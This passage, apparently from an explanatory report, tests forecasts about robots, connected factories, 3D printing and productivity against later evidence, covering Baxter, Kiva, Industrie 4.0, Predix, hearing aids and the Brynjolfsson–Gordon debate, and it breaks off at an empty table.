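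Baxter cost about $20,000, and a factory worker could learn to teach it in under an hour. The worker took hold of its wrist and moved the arm through the job while the motors carried the weight, so no programmer was needed. Schwab quoted a 2013 news article reporting that manufacturers' response had been "overwhelming" and that Rethink had sold all the robots it could make through April.

### Moravec's paradox

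Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out in 1988 that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts far more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Evolution may explain the difference, since animals have been refining sight, balance and grip for hundreds of millions of years, and people use these skills without noticing how much work their brains are doing. Formal reasoning is recent and feels hard, but it takes comparatively little calculation.

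Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that Brooks hoped to make some headway against the paradox. The bolder claim, that Baxter was "blowing past" it, went well beyond Brooks's own view. In Xconomy's *Baxter Meets World* (2014), he conceded that the robot had less dexterity and poorer vision than a person, but argued that it could pay for itself by working longer shifts. In *The Surprising Reason Why Robots Have Faces*, Brooks (2016) said of tasks that need dexterity that "our robots are no good at it".

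Rethink had also left out some of the hardest parts of the problem. People had to wheel Baxter from place to place, and its hands were either suction cups or two parallel fingers, a design robot makers had developed in the 1960s.

### Springs instead of precision

What was new about Baxter was mostly in its joints. A conventional industrial arm works by position: engineers fix each part in a known place, and strong motors and precise gears bring the hand back to that place to within about a tenth of a millimetre. Baxter had a spring between the gearbox and each joint, a device that two MIT researchers had invented. Sensors measured how far the spring bent, and this gave the force on the arm:

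force = stiffness of the spring × distance it bends

The arm could therefore stop when it bumped into somebody, or slide a part along a surface until it met an edge, as a person does when fitting a key in the dark.

The springs were also meant to save money. According to MIT News, Rethink replaced costly mechanical components with computation. Software corrected for troublesome gears, and cameras found objects without exact positioning. This was a bet on the central idea of *The Second Machine Age*, that computing gets cheaper so fast that substituting it for other things saves money.

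Baxter's springs could also bend when they were not meant to. If one joint is a tenth of a degree out, the hand at the end of a metre-long arm is off by about 1.7 millimetres, seventeen times the error that factories were used to. Software had to correct these errors. In ASME's *Rise and Fall of Rethink Robotics*, Paul Maeder, an investor on Rethink's board, said that this software cost more than competitors' software. He also said that the springs were so basic to the design that the company could not remove them without starting again.

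### How Rethink failed

Brooks said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2021 that he had wanted a $3,000 robot with plastic gears, cheap enough for a small firm to treat as a running cost and replace when it wore out. He meant to sell it to people who had never owned a robot and so had no expectations it could fail to meet. His control engineers complained that the plastic gears turned unevenly, and a colleague promised metal ones in six weeks, but they took two years. Then the chief executive insisted on two arms, and the price reached $25,000.

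At that price the likely buyers were factories that already had robots, and they wanted precision to a tenth of a millimetre. Brooks told them they didn't need it because a robot could fit parts together by feel, as people do, but he could not persuade them. Rethink then built Sawyer, a more precise robot with one arm. By Brooks's account, it cost $35,000 and required two more years of work on the same kind of uneven gearing he had hoped to avoid. He blames himself for letting others talk him out of the original plan.

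Nobody can test whether the $3,000 robot would have sold, and Brooks now thinks $5,000 was more realistic. Customers' experience gives some reason to doubt it. Rapid-Line, a metalworking company in Michigan, bought two Baxters in 2015 to load its cutting machines, but the robots missed their marks and staff spent a lot of time troubleshooting. A cheaper robot would have taken up just as much of their time. Baxter's main rival, Universal Robots of Denmark, charged about $50,000 and sold far more, so price was not what held Baxter back. Universal's arms were safe to work beside, as Baxter was, but they were also as precise as factories expected.

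| | Rethink Robotics | Universal Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Robots sold by 2015 | about 1,000, many to universities | more than 8,000 |
| One Californian distributor's first year | none | 18 |
| Outcome | closed in October 2018 | 25,000th robot sold in September 2018 |

The sales figures come from *Inside the Rethink Robotics shutdown* (Crowe, 2018). Crowe interviewed a dozen of Rethink's former distributors and integrators, who liked the idea but said the robots did not perform as advertised.

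Maeder added that Rethink had overrated flexibility. Baxter's main advantage was that a worker could quickly teach it a new job, but few manufacturers cared because they seldom rearrange their lines. Brynjolfsson and McAfee were right that ordinary robots could not do tasks like the jelly-jar example, but that did not mean factories would pay for a less precise robot to do them.

By 2018 Rethink had spent nearly all of the $150 million it had raised. Its preferred buyer, which was Chinese, withdrew because it feared that the US government committee that reviews foreign investment would block the sale. Brooks says that every group of buyers that reached a detailed inspection had Chinese money in it. Of the two remaining bidders, one drove off the other with legal pressure and a higher offer, dropped out when Rethink had no cash left, and then bought the assets for a thirtieth of what it had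 offered a week earlier. Politics affected how the company ended, but Rethink needed a buyer because too few factories had bought its robots.

Some of Baxter's ideas outlived the company. Brooks is proudest of getting robots "out of the cage", and other makers now sell arms that work beside people and learn a movement when a worker guides them by hand. Crowe repeated a prediction that these collaborative robots would rise from 3 per cent of robot sales to 34 per cent by 2025, but they had reached only about 10 per cent in 2023.

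### Kiva

Kiva Systems, another company near Boston that appears in *The Second Machine Age*, succeeded by giving its robots a much simpler job. They are motorised platforms that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker, who picks out what a customer has ordered. They steer by barcodes on the floor in an area closed to people, so they hardly need to recognise anything. The worker does the gripping, which is the hard part for a robot according to Moravec's paradox.

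Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million and kept the robots for its own warehouses. In mid-2025 it announced that it had deployed one million robots, many of them derived from Kiva's design. Rethink sold a few thousand robots at most. Kiva's customers had to rearrange their buildings around the machines. A company that handles millions of parcels can spread that expense, but the small factories Rethink was trying to serve could not.

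### Five million robots

Kiva's platforms don't count as industrial robots. The definition used by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, covers reprogrammable arms that move in at least three axes. The IFR lists warehouse carriers under "professional service robots". Companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025, including 117,000 for transport and logistics, according to IFR (2026).

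Factories had a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025 and installed more than 600,000 that year, 11 per cent more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). The federation estimates the total from sales, assuming that each robot lasts twelve years.

| Country | Installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
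|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

The top five countries account for about four-fifths of the world's new robots, and China alone for 59 per cent. Chinese companies made 55 per cent of the robots that Chinese factories installed. Electronics (96,400), cars (78,900), and metal and machinery (78,700) together took 72 per cent of the robots installed in China, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These industries make large numbers of identical things, the kind of work in which robots had always done best.

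Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, gives a different ranking because it adjusts for a country's size. In the federation's figures for 2023, South Korea had 1,012, China 470, Germany 429, Japan 419 and the United States 295. The world average was 162, and even South Korea had about ten manufacturing workers for each robot.

Schwab, citing the International Federation of Robotics, put the world's working robots at 1.1 million, a figure several years out of date when his book appeared. The World Economic Forum's *This is how industrial robots and automation have actually increased the need* gives 1.63 million for 2015. From that base, the stock tripled in ten years, growing by about 12 per cent a year. That is fast for heavy equipment, but Brynjolfsson and McAfee put the growth of computing power at 59 per cent a year. Schwab also repeated a claim that machines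 do 80 per cent of the work in making a car. This may be fair for welding and painting, but people still do most of the final assembly.

The federation forecasts 806,000 installations in 2029, which would continue the trend. The price of ordinary robots has meanwhile fallen to about that of Baxter. IFR's *Top 5 Global Robotics Trends 2026* values a year's installations at $16.7 billion, or around $30,000 a robot, excluding fixtures and programming.

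### Robots and productivity across countries

The statistics do not show whether robots make an economy more productive, because firms that are already growing may buy more of them. *Robots at work*, by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, was among the first systematic studies of the question. It combined the federation's records of robot deliveries with data on output, hours and capital for 14 industries in 17 rich countries, and compared how much each industry's robot density rose between 1993 and 2007 with how much its productivity rose.

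To separate cause from effect, they needed something that made an industry likely to use robots but did not otherwise affect its growth. Graetz (2015), in *Robots at Work*, a set of slides on the study, describes how they matched the tasks that robots can do, such as welding and painting, to the titles of human occupations to measure how replaceable each industry's workers were. An industry with many welders would be likely to buy robots as prices fell, whether or not it was thriving. The method is reasonable, though industries with many welders may also differ in other ways that affect productivity.

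The published version of *Robots at work* (2018) estimates that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. It also finds that they raised total factor productivity and lowered prices. Total employment did not fall significantly, but low-skilled workers' share of it fell.

A gain of 0.36 percentage points a year raises output per hour by about 5 per cent over fourteen years, and it accounted for about a sixth of productivity growth in the sample. Graetz and Michaels compared it with an estimate that steam added 0.35 points a year to British labour productivity between 1850 and 1910, a period about four times as long. This is some of the best evidence for the comparison with steam that is central to *The Second Machine Age*, but it comes from conventional caged robots rather than the kind that Baxter represented.

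### Robots and jobs in American towns

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University studied places instead of industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, divided the United States into 722 commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries in this way:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

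If carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with a fifth of its jobs in car plants has an exposure of two, and a town with a hundredth has an exposure of 0.1. Acemoglu and Restrepo used robot growth in other countries' industries because American firms might have bought robots in response to domestic troubles that were also reducing employment.

Between 1990 and 2007 American industry added about one robot per thousand workers. According to MIT Sloan, this reduced the share of the population in work by 0.39 percentage points and average wages by 0.77 per cent, relative to areas with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six jobs in its area. After accounting for the gains to people elsewhere from cheaper goods, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated smaller national effects of 0.2 percentage points on employment and 0.42 per cent on wages.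 This is equivalent to about three jobs lost per robot, or some 400,000 in all, less than a third of one per cent of American employment.

They also checked whether the most exposed areas were already declining, and found no difference in trend before 1990. The national figure is less certain than the local one because they had to infer it from a model of trade between zones. The results also depend heavily on the car industry, which used more robots than any other American industry.

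### Later studies of robots and jobs

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues applied a similar method to German regions from 1994 to 2014. They found no fall in total employment, even though Germany had far more robots per worker than the United States. New service jobs offset the losses in manufacturing. Most workers in exposed factories kept their employer, often moving to different tasks, but the factories stopped hiring young people. German law and works councils, which make dismissals difficult, may explain part of the difference from the United States.

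Robots look even better in studies of individual firms, at least at first. *Robots and Firms* (2021), by Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka, followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots produced 20 to 25 per cent more within four years and increased employment by about 10 per cent on average, while firms that did not adopt them lost jobs.

Counting jobs firm by firm can miss those losses. Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Restrepo, in *Competing with Robots* (2020), found the same pattern in France, where only 598 of 55,390 manufacturers adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters hired more people as they took business from competitors, but total employment in their industries fell.

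Together, these studies support *The Second Machine Age* on bounty and spread, since output rose and less skilled workers did worse almost everywhere. They give much weaker support to the fear of mass unemployment. But the two best-known studies end in 2007, and factories bought nearly all the robots they now use after that. Neither study covers China, which has around 2 million of the world's 5 million robots, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

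### Humanoids and robots that learn

The latest attempt at the jelly-jar problem is the humanoid robot, which has two arms and usually two legs. Its makers argue that a machine with a human shape could take over any manual job without the redesign of the workplace that Kiva required. Most of them train it with neural networks instead of programming each movement. In a common method, a person steers the robot through a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times, and the network learns to imitate the recordings. Baxter stored a task that somebody had shown it, whereas these systems can cope with variations, such as a towel crumpled in a new way.

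The demonstrations have improved a great deal. In 2025 Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company, showed wheeled two-armed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in houses that had not been part of their training, although the robots made mistakes. Other companies have released videos of humanoids folding laundry or loading dishwashers. Such videos show that a robot did a task at least once, but usually not how often it failed, how long it took or whether a person was steering it.

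Examples of humanoid robots doing actual work are scarce. Figure, a Californian company, reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent about 1,250 hours placing more than 90,000 metal parts for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. This was real production work, but 1,250 hours is less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Agility Robotics reported the same month that its robot Digit had moved 100,000 plastic bins at a warehouse in Georgia since mid-2024, or about 200 a day. Elon Musk had planned to make thousands of Tesla's Optimus robots in 2025, but he told investors in January 2026 that Tesla's factories were not yet using them in any material way.

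The market research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025, mostly from China. That is about one for every 46 industrial robots installed, and many went to laboratories, schools and shows. Makers now face pressure to prove that humanoids work efficiently in real workplaces, according to Digital Watch's *Robotics industry sets out key trends for 2026*.

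Brooks is among the best-known sceptics. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), he argued that companies are collecting the wrong data. Videos of hands record movement but leave out touch and force, which people rely on when they reach into a bag for their keys. He quotes a colleague, Benjie Holson, who estimates that robots trained by demonstration are accurate to between one and three centimetres. That is precise enough for handling towels, but Baxter's customers had wanted accuracy to a tenth of a millimetre.

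His second objection is that today's walking robots, which balance by pumping energy through powerful motors, can strike anybody nearby with their legs when they fall. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its weight by eight, so the small models that seem safe at trade fairs are a poor guide to the safety of full-sized ones. Brooks advises people to stay three metres away.

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks added that hardware takes even longer to come into wide use than software, which typically needs 20 years. He dismisses many home demonstrations as "humanoid theater" on tidy film sets, and expects robots to remain far less dexterous than people beyond 2036. He has a stake in the question, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid makers for investors. He also admits that machines learned language from data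 much sooner than many of his colleagues expected. But he has relevant experience, having tried to sell factories Baxter, a robot that was easy to teach but imprecise.

His safety argument has the clearest support in practice. Agility keeps Digit in an area closed to people while it works, much as carmakers have long done with welding robots.

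## Connected factories and 3D printing

Baxter's makers bet that manufacturers wanted flexibility. At about the same time, German engineers were making a similar bet on whole factories that could switch products without stopping, so that a customer could order a single item for little more than the price of a mass-produced one.

Factories make things in batches because setting up a machine for a new part takes time. Suppose a machine takes an hour to set up and then six minutes to make each part. A single part takes 66 minutes, but in a batch of a hundred each part takes an average of 6.6 minutes. If software cuts the set-up to one minute, a single part takes seven minutes and batch size hardly matters. 3D printing also reduces set-up, because it does not need moulds or special tools.

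### The German plan

Henning Kagermann, Wolf-Dieter Lukas and Wolfgang Wahlster introduced *Industrie 4.0* to the public in an article for an engineers' newspaper in April 2011. Kagermann headed acatech and had run the software company SAP, Lukas was an official at the research ministry, and Wahlster directed the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Die Chancen von Industrie 4.0* (2016), the idea grew out of AI research on giving products their own memory.

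The full plan is in Forschungsunion and acatech's *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (2013), the report that Merkel received in Hannover. Its working group identified each earlier industrial revolution by its factory equipment: the mechanical loom of 1784, the production lines of Cincinnati's slaughterhouses in 1870, and the first programmable controller in 1969. The fourth would come from "cyber-physical systems", meaning machines, warehouses and products with small built-in computers that sense what is happening and exchange data over the internet. The group said that English speakers usually called the same development the third industrial revolution.

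Engineers would also need a digital model of the product and the plant, now usually called a *digital twin*. They would write rules that software would use to put together a suitable arrangement of machines for each order, instead of fixing the sequence in advance.

The working group's example was a Volkswagen with Porsche seats. Both brands belong to the same company, but a conventional line couldn't build the car because its stations stood in a fixed sequence and ran software written for that sequence. In the planned factory, the customer's order would go directly into the digital model, which would generate the parts list and machine instructions. The unfinished car would carry its own identification and travel by itself to whichever station could do the next job. The station would recognise it, load the right program and fit the seats. If the seats were late, the car would go to other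 stations first and return. Sensors would record every step, and after the sale the car would keep this record and could report signs of wear.

The group promised that factories would make single items profitably, recover faster from breakdowns and waste less energy. One of its examples was a welding line for car bodies that stayed switched on all weekend so it could restart immediately on Monday. Shutting down the idle parts would cut the line's weekly consumption from 45,000 kilowatt-hours to about 40,000, a worthwhile saving that probably doesn't require an industrial revolution.

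A study by Bitkom, the German digital industry's trade association, and the Fraunhofer research institute forecast that the programme would add €78 billion of value in six sectors by 2025, or 1.7 per cent of extra growth a year (cited in Bitkom 2015). Over the twelve years from 2013, that is about 23 per cent. German factories produced roughly a tenth less in 2025 than in 2018. More expensive energy and Chinese competition caused much of the decline, and it doesn't refute a forecast of extra output, but nobody can now identify the €78 billion in the statistics.

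### How far the factories have come

In January 2013, 131 of 278 German companies surveyed said they were dealing with Industrie 4.0 in some way, but only 33 were putting it into practice. By early 2016 about half of German firms used Industrie 4.0 technologies, according to a representative survey described in Das Progressive Zentrum's *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, but these technologies made up only about 5 per cent of the average firm's assets.

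The latest figures have the same problem. Bitkom's 2026 survey of 555 manufacturers with at least 100 employees found that 97 per cent used at least one Industrie 4.0 application, up from 71 per cent in its survey a year earlier. But use of digital twins fell from 48 to 45 per cent between the two surveys, and use of 3D printing fell from 43 to 40 per cent, judging by Bitkom's separate figures for 2025. A change in what counted as an application is therefore a more likely explanation for the rise than rapid modernisation. In 2026 half the companies still called themselves laggards, and only 10 per cent thought Germany led the world in Industrie 4.0, while 34 per cent named China.

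Smaller firms are further behind. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 29 per cent of firms with ten or more employees used internet-connected devices in 2021, including 48 per cent of large firms and 26 per cent of small ones. The most common use was securing the premises, so the figure includes firms whose connected devices do nothing for production. In a 2018 US Census Bureau survey answered by more than 500,000 firms of all sizes, only about 1 per cent used radio tags to track objects.

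A better measure is how well the machines work together. Fjodorovs and Dieterle (2026), in *15 Jahre Industrie 4.0*, use acatech's scale of six stages:

| Stage | What the company can do |
|---|---|
| 1. Computerisation | Run individual machines and offices by computer |
| 2. Connectivity | Link those systems to one another |
| 3. Visibility | See what is happening now |
| 4. Transparency | Work out why it is happening |
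| 5. Prediction | Estimate what will happen next |
| 6. Adaptability | Let the plant respond on its own |

The 2013 plan describes factories at stage six. One study of international companies found an average stage of 2.4, and 2.34 for those in Europe, so the typical firm has connected its systems but can't yet monitor its whole production in real time. These scores come from surveys and are imprecise, but other surveys support the same conclusion.

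Some plants have gone much further. A Continental tyre factory calculates the chance that a tyre will end up as scrap during its production. In Halle, a pressing plant that Porsche built with the machine maker Schuler uses AI to analyse each batch of aluminium or steel and adjusts the press before the first stroke, so that the metal doesn't crack. Fjodorovs and Dieterle describe examples from seven companies, but they present only the Halle plant as built for very small batches. Most of the others help a company make the same things with fewer faults, which is useful but an older aim than putting Porsche seats in a Volkswagen.

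Siemens's electronics plant in Amberg, the best-known German showpiece, raised its output eightfold between 1989 and the mid-2010s with about the same number of staff, a rise of more than 8 per cent a year. Most of the gain came before the term Industrie 4.0 came into use.

### Why it is hard to connect a factory

Fjodorovs and Dieterle follow the design of a single part to show why factory software is difficult to connect. Engineers draw the part in one program. The purchasing department needs the drawing as a list of materials in a second, and quality control needs the dimensions in a third. A fourth turns the drawing into cutting instructions, and a fifth has to send these to the right machine at the right time. Each program came from a different supplier and defines "part" differently.

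If a factory has ten such systems and links every pair directly, it needs 45 connections (10 × 9 ÷ 2). With one common standard, it needs only ten. Standards exist, but engineers still have to define many links again for each project because factories contain machines of different ages and makes. Workers often type in data by hand, sometimes in an office at the end of the shift. In a survey reported in Bitkom's *Mangelnde IT-Infrastruktur und Daten bremsen Einsatz digitaler Zwillinge* (2026), half the companies thought that digital twins often fail for lack of IT infrastructure.

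Newer factories have an advantage here. According to Hannover Messe's *China is shaping the future, while Europe struggles with the past* (2026), old computer systems and scattered data are holding back Germany, Austria and Switzerland, while China leads in digital twins, automation and AI. Fjodorovs and Dieterle report that many firms also doubt the programme is meant for them, because they find it too big, abstract or academic, or think themselves too small or specialised to benefit.

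Some evidence suggests that firms that persist benefit. Erik Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran studied more than 30,000 American factories in *The Power of Prediction* (2021). Factories that used data to predict demand or breakdowns were roughly 1 to 3 per cent more productive, but only if they also had strong IT, educated workers or continuous-flow production. *De-routinization in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2024), by Arntz, Genz and colleagues, likewise found that only some German adopters drove the shift away from routine work, and that it was the large ones that replaced routine jobs.

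### Predix and the Forum's lighthouses

General Electric (GE) made the largest American bet on connected machines. It sold jet engines, turbines and medical scanners, and wanted to collect data from them on a software platform called Predix. Customers would pay to learn when a machine was about to fail, and other manufacturers would write applications for the platform, as developers do for phones. In 2015 GE's chief executive, Jeff Immelt, aimed for $15 billion in software revenue by 2020 and a place among the world's ten largest software companies.

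GE soon abandoned its plan to run its own data centres and rented space from Amazon and Microsoft. In 2017 it stopped work on Predix for two months to fix technical problems. Immelt left that year, and in December 2018 GE announced that it would move its industrial software into a separate company with about $1.2 billion in annual revenue, less than a tenth of the target. The software instead became part of GE Vernova, the energy company that GE spun off in 2024. GE Vernova then agreed to sell the factory software for $600 million.

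Monitoring worked on GE's own engines and turbines, for which GE had the drawings and decades of repair records. A general platform had to work with other companies' machines. Apps sell millions of copies because phones are nearly alike, but a model that predicts the failure of one pump may not work on the pump beside it.

The World Economic Forum offers more encouraging evidence. In 2018 it started the Global Lighthouse Network to recognise model factories, working with McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on this kind of project. By late 2025 the network had more than 200 sites, about two-fifths of them in China. Companies apply, and a panel of experts chooses sites that have combined several digital technologies and can show large measured improvements. The reported gains are impressive partly because the panel selects for them. The list shows what the technology can do when used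 well, but a manager who wants to know what an average plant would gain also needs results from plants where it disappointed.

### The trillion sensors

The Forum's 2015 survey forecast a trillion internet-connected sensors by 2025, and Schwab added that more than 50 billion devices would be online by 2020. About 12 billion devices were online in 2020, or about 22 billion including phones and computers. IoT Analytics, a market research firm, estimates that 21 billion devices were connected at the end of 2025, not counting phones and computers.

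A device may contain several sensors, but the 21 billion devices would need an average of nearly fifty each to reach a trillion. A good phone has about a dozen, and many connected things, such as electricity meters and door locks, need only one or two. Even an average of ten would give 210 billion sensors, about a fifth of the forecast.

According to a publisher's synopsis of Schwab's book on the bookseller Blackwell's site, there were 6.4 billion connected devices at the time and there would be a trillion "in under a decade". That requires growth of about 75 per cent a year for nine years. The number has grown by about 14 per cent a year, roughly tripling.

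The forecasters reasoned that sensors were becoming so cheap that companies could put them in anything. But somebody also has to install each one, keep it powered and act on its data. If a trillion sensors ran on batteries that lasted ten years, people would have to change about 274 million batteries a day. Schwab's example is a high-pressure hose that gives warning before it bursts. That sensor is worth the trouble because a burst hose can injure people and stop a factory, whereas most objects do less damage when they fail.

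### How 3D printing works

A 3D printer builds an object in layers. Software cuts a digital model into thin slices, and the printer makes each slice on top of the last. The cheapest printers draw the slices with a thread of melted plastic. Metal printers commonly spread a thin layer of powder, melt the shape of the slice with a laser, lower the platform slightly and spread the next layer. A part ten centimetres tall needs 2,000 layers if each is 0.05 millimetres thick.

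A 3D printer can make a part with internal channels almost as easily as a solid block, and it can switch designs when someone loads a new file. But it works slowly, the surface often needs finishing, and a part may be weaker between its layers than along them.

Most plastic products come from injection moulding, in which a machine forces hot plastic into a steel mould and ejects the part seconds later. The mould is expensive, but the manufacturer pays for it only once. The cost of each part is:

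unit cost = cost of the mould ÷ number of parts + cost of making one more

Suppose the mould costs $20,000 and each moulded part then costs 50 cents, while a printed part costs $5 and needs no mould.

| Parts made | Moulded, each | Printed, each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200.50 | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $20.50 | $5.00 |
| 4,444 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 100,000 | $0.70 | $5.00 |

The break-even point is $20,000 ÷ ($5.00 − $0.50), or about 4,444 parts. The printing cost per part barely falls with volume because every part takes the same printer time and material. Printing several parts at once helps, but only until the printer is full.

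Better printers raise the break-even point. If the price of a printed part halves to $2.50, printing is cheaper up to 10,000 parts, and at $1 it is cheaper up to 40,000. But toys, bottles and kitchenware sell in the hundreds of thousands or millions, and at those volumes printing is cheaper only if its cost per part falls nearly to that of moulding. The four-fifths of respondents to the Forum's survey who expected printers to make 5 per cent of consumer products by 2025 were in effect forecasting a collapse in the cost of printing.

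### A nozzle, a shoe and a car

GE had far more success with printing than with Predix. Schwab's appendix mentions the fuel nozzle for GE's LEAP jet engine, which the company was still testing. Workers had to join about 20 pieces to make earlier nozzle tips. GE printed the tip as one piece, which made it a quarter lighter and, according to the company, five times as durable. Each engine needs 19 tips. GE's plant in Auburn, Alabama, printed its 30,000th tip in 2018 and its 100,000th in 2021, enough for about 5,260 engines.

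The nozzle fits the arithmetic above because airlines buy thousands of engines, not millions, and will pay a lot for a part that lasts longer. Its fuel passages also curl around inside the metal, a shape that is very difficult to make any other way.

Adidas tried to bring both kinds of flexibility to running shoes. It opened a "Speedfactory" in Ansbach, Germany, and another near Atlanta, where robots and computer-controlled knitting machines would make shoes close to customers and get new designs into shops in days or weeks. Each plant was supposed to produce about 500,000 pairs a year, so together they would have made about one in 400 of the some 400 million pairs Adidas was then selling annually. In November 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both plants, and it moved some of the methods to suppliers in China and Vietnam.

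The machines suited running shoes with knitted uppers but not the company's classic leather shoes, so a factory meant to be flexible could make only part of the range. The Asian suppliers were already flexible because they had many skilled workers and makers of soles, laces and fabric nearby.

Local Motors, a small company in Arizona, printed the body and frame of a car called the Strati at a Chicago trade show in 2014. The printing took about 44 hours, and the motor, battery and wheels came from an existing electric car, the Renault Twizy. The company promised a version that customers could drive on the highway but never delivered it. It turned to a slow driverless shuttle bus and closed in January 2022. At 44 hours a car, one printer running nonstop would make about 200 cars a year, while an ordinary assembly line, which finishes about one a minute, makes that many in a little over three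 hours.

### Hearing aids and world trade

Schwab warned in his appendix that printing would reduce demand for global supply chains, because people would print goods where they needed them. The Dutch bank ING went further in 2017, estimating that printing might eliminate almost a quarter of world trade by 2060.

In *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade?*, a World Bank study first released in 2019, Caroline Freund, Alen Mulabdic and Michele Ruta tested whether 3D printing reduces trade. They chose hearing aids because the industry had switched almost entirely to printing the shells within about 500 days. Each shell has to fit one person's ear, so manufacturers can't use one mould for thousands of customers. If printing reduces trade, trade in hearing aids should have fallen.

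Trade in hearing aids rose by roughly 60 per cent more than the researchers would have expected from trade in similar goods. Printing made hearing aids better and cheaper to produce, so people bought more of them, and the countries that had exported them before continued to do so. Hearing aids are also easy to trade because they weigh a few grams and cost little to post. Among 35 other products that manufacturers partly print, the researchers found smaller gains for heavier goods. A single product that switched fully to printing is a thin basis for predictions about furniture or car parts, but it is better evidence than a forecast for 2060.

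### Consumer goods and organs

Wohlers, a research firm that has tracked 3D printing for decades, put the industry's worldwide revenue at $14.7 billion in 2024, up from $4.1 billion in 2014, which is growth of about 14 per cent a year. The world's factories add more than $16 trillion of value a year, so 3D printing still amounts to less than a thousandth of manufacturing. If 3D printing kept growing at that pace and all other manufacturing did not grow, it would need more than thirty years to reach 5 per cent of the total.

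Home 3D printing has done well as a hobby. According to Schwab, manufacturers shipped almost 133,000 3D printers of all kinds in 2014. The market research firm Context estimates that they shipped more than a million cheap ones in the first quarter of 2025 alone. Owners mostly make models, toys, brackets and spare parts, and still buy nearly everything else.

3D printing has reached the mass market where the alternative is machining or handwork rather than moulding. Apple prints the titanium cases of its latest watches in more than 900 layers because the usual method, cutting each case from a solid block, wastes much of the metal. Align Technology makes around a million different Invisalign transparent plastic braces a day by printing models of each patient's teeth and shaping a sheet of plastic over each model. Without printing, every patient would need a set of handmade models.

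Medical printing has a similar divide between solid parts and living ones. Surgeons now routinely use printed metal implants for spines and hips, which developed from work such as the printed vertebra that doctors in Beijing implanted in a boy with cancer in 2014. Nobody has transplanted a printed liver, although three-quarters of the Forum's respondents expected this by 2025. Cells die unless they are within a fraction of a millimetre of a blood vessel, so a thick organ needs a dense network of vessels, many finer than a hair, that can carry blood as soon as the surgeon connects the organ.

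Thin tissues are easier because oxygen can soak in from the surroundings. In 2022 an American company announced that a woman had received an outer ear printed from her own cartilage cells, and in 2023 surgeons in Seoul transplanted a printed windpipe containing donors' cells. ARPA-H, a US government agency for medical research, is now paying several teams to develop printed livers and kidneys.

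## The productivity bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

American factories have hardly become more productive, although Schwab expected robots, connected machines and 3D printers to transform them. Their output per hour grew by 0.3 per cent a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026, according to the December edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Over the previous twelve years it had grown by 0.1 per cent a year. In the nonfarm business sector as a whole, which produces about three-quarters of American output, output per hour grew by 2.3 per cent a year from the end of 2019. The bureau measures productivity somewhat differently in the two sectors, but the faster growth of the 2020s evidently came mostly from outside the factories.

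Economists disagree about whether AI caused the faster growth and whether it will last, and two of them, Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, have bet on the outcome. *The Second Machine Age* tried to answer Gordon with its argument about combining inventions.

### The great inventions

Gordon made his case in a 2012 paper, *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?*, and at length in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that between about 1870 and 1900, inventors developed electric light and power, the internal combustion engine, running water with indoor plumbing, new chemicals and new means of communication. The offshoots of these inventions took until about 1970 to spread. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Is Growth Getting Harder?* (2013) lists some of them, including home appliances, aeroplanes, supermarkets, suburbs, plastics and films.

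Many of these gains could happen only once. Travellers went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet by 1958, and airliners have not become faster since. Heating and air conditioning made homes comfortable all year, leaving little to improve. Gordon quotes an estimate that a North Carolina housewife in 1885 walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Piped water ended that chore, and her granddaughters could take paid work.

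Gordon thinks computers brought a smaller gain of the same kind. They took over typing, filing, bookkeeping and stock control, and by about 2005 most offices and shops had finished the change. The devices that followed were smaller and more entertaining but raised output less. He asks readers whether they would rather keep everything invented up to 2002, including running water and indoor toilets, or have everything invented since but give up running water and toilets, and most people choose the first.

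That thought experiment is memorable but a little loaded, because it compares one decade of inventions with something people cannot live comfortably without. Running water would beat the inventions of most other decades too. Gordon's figures for total factor productivity (TFP) are better evidence. TFP grew by 1.89 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, 0.57 per cent from 1970 to 1994, 1.03 per cent from 1994 to 2004 and 0.40 per cent from 2004 to 2014. The computer age's fastest growth, from 1994 to 2004, was a little over half the 1920 to 1970 rate and lasted a fifth as long.

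Gordon forecast that output per hour would grow by about 1.2 per cent a year from 2015 to 2040, or roughly 35 per cent in total. It has already risen by nearly half that amount in the seven years since the end of 2019.

### The record since 1947

The bureau keeps revising these statistics, and the figures in this table come from different years' editions, so small differences between rows mean little.

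| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
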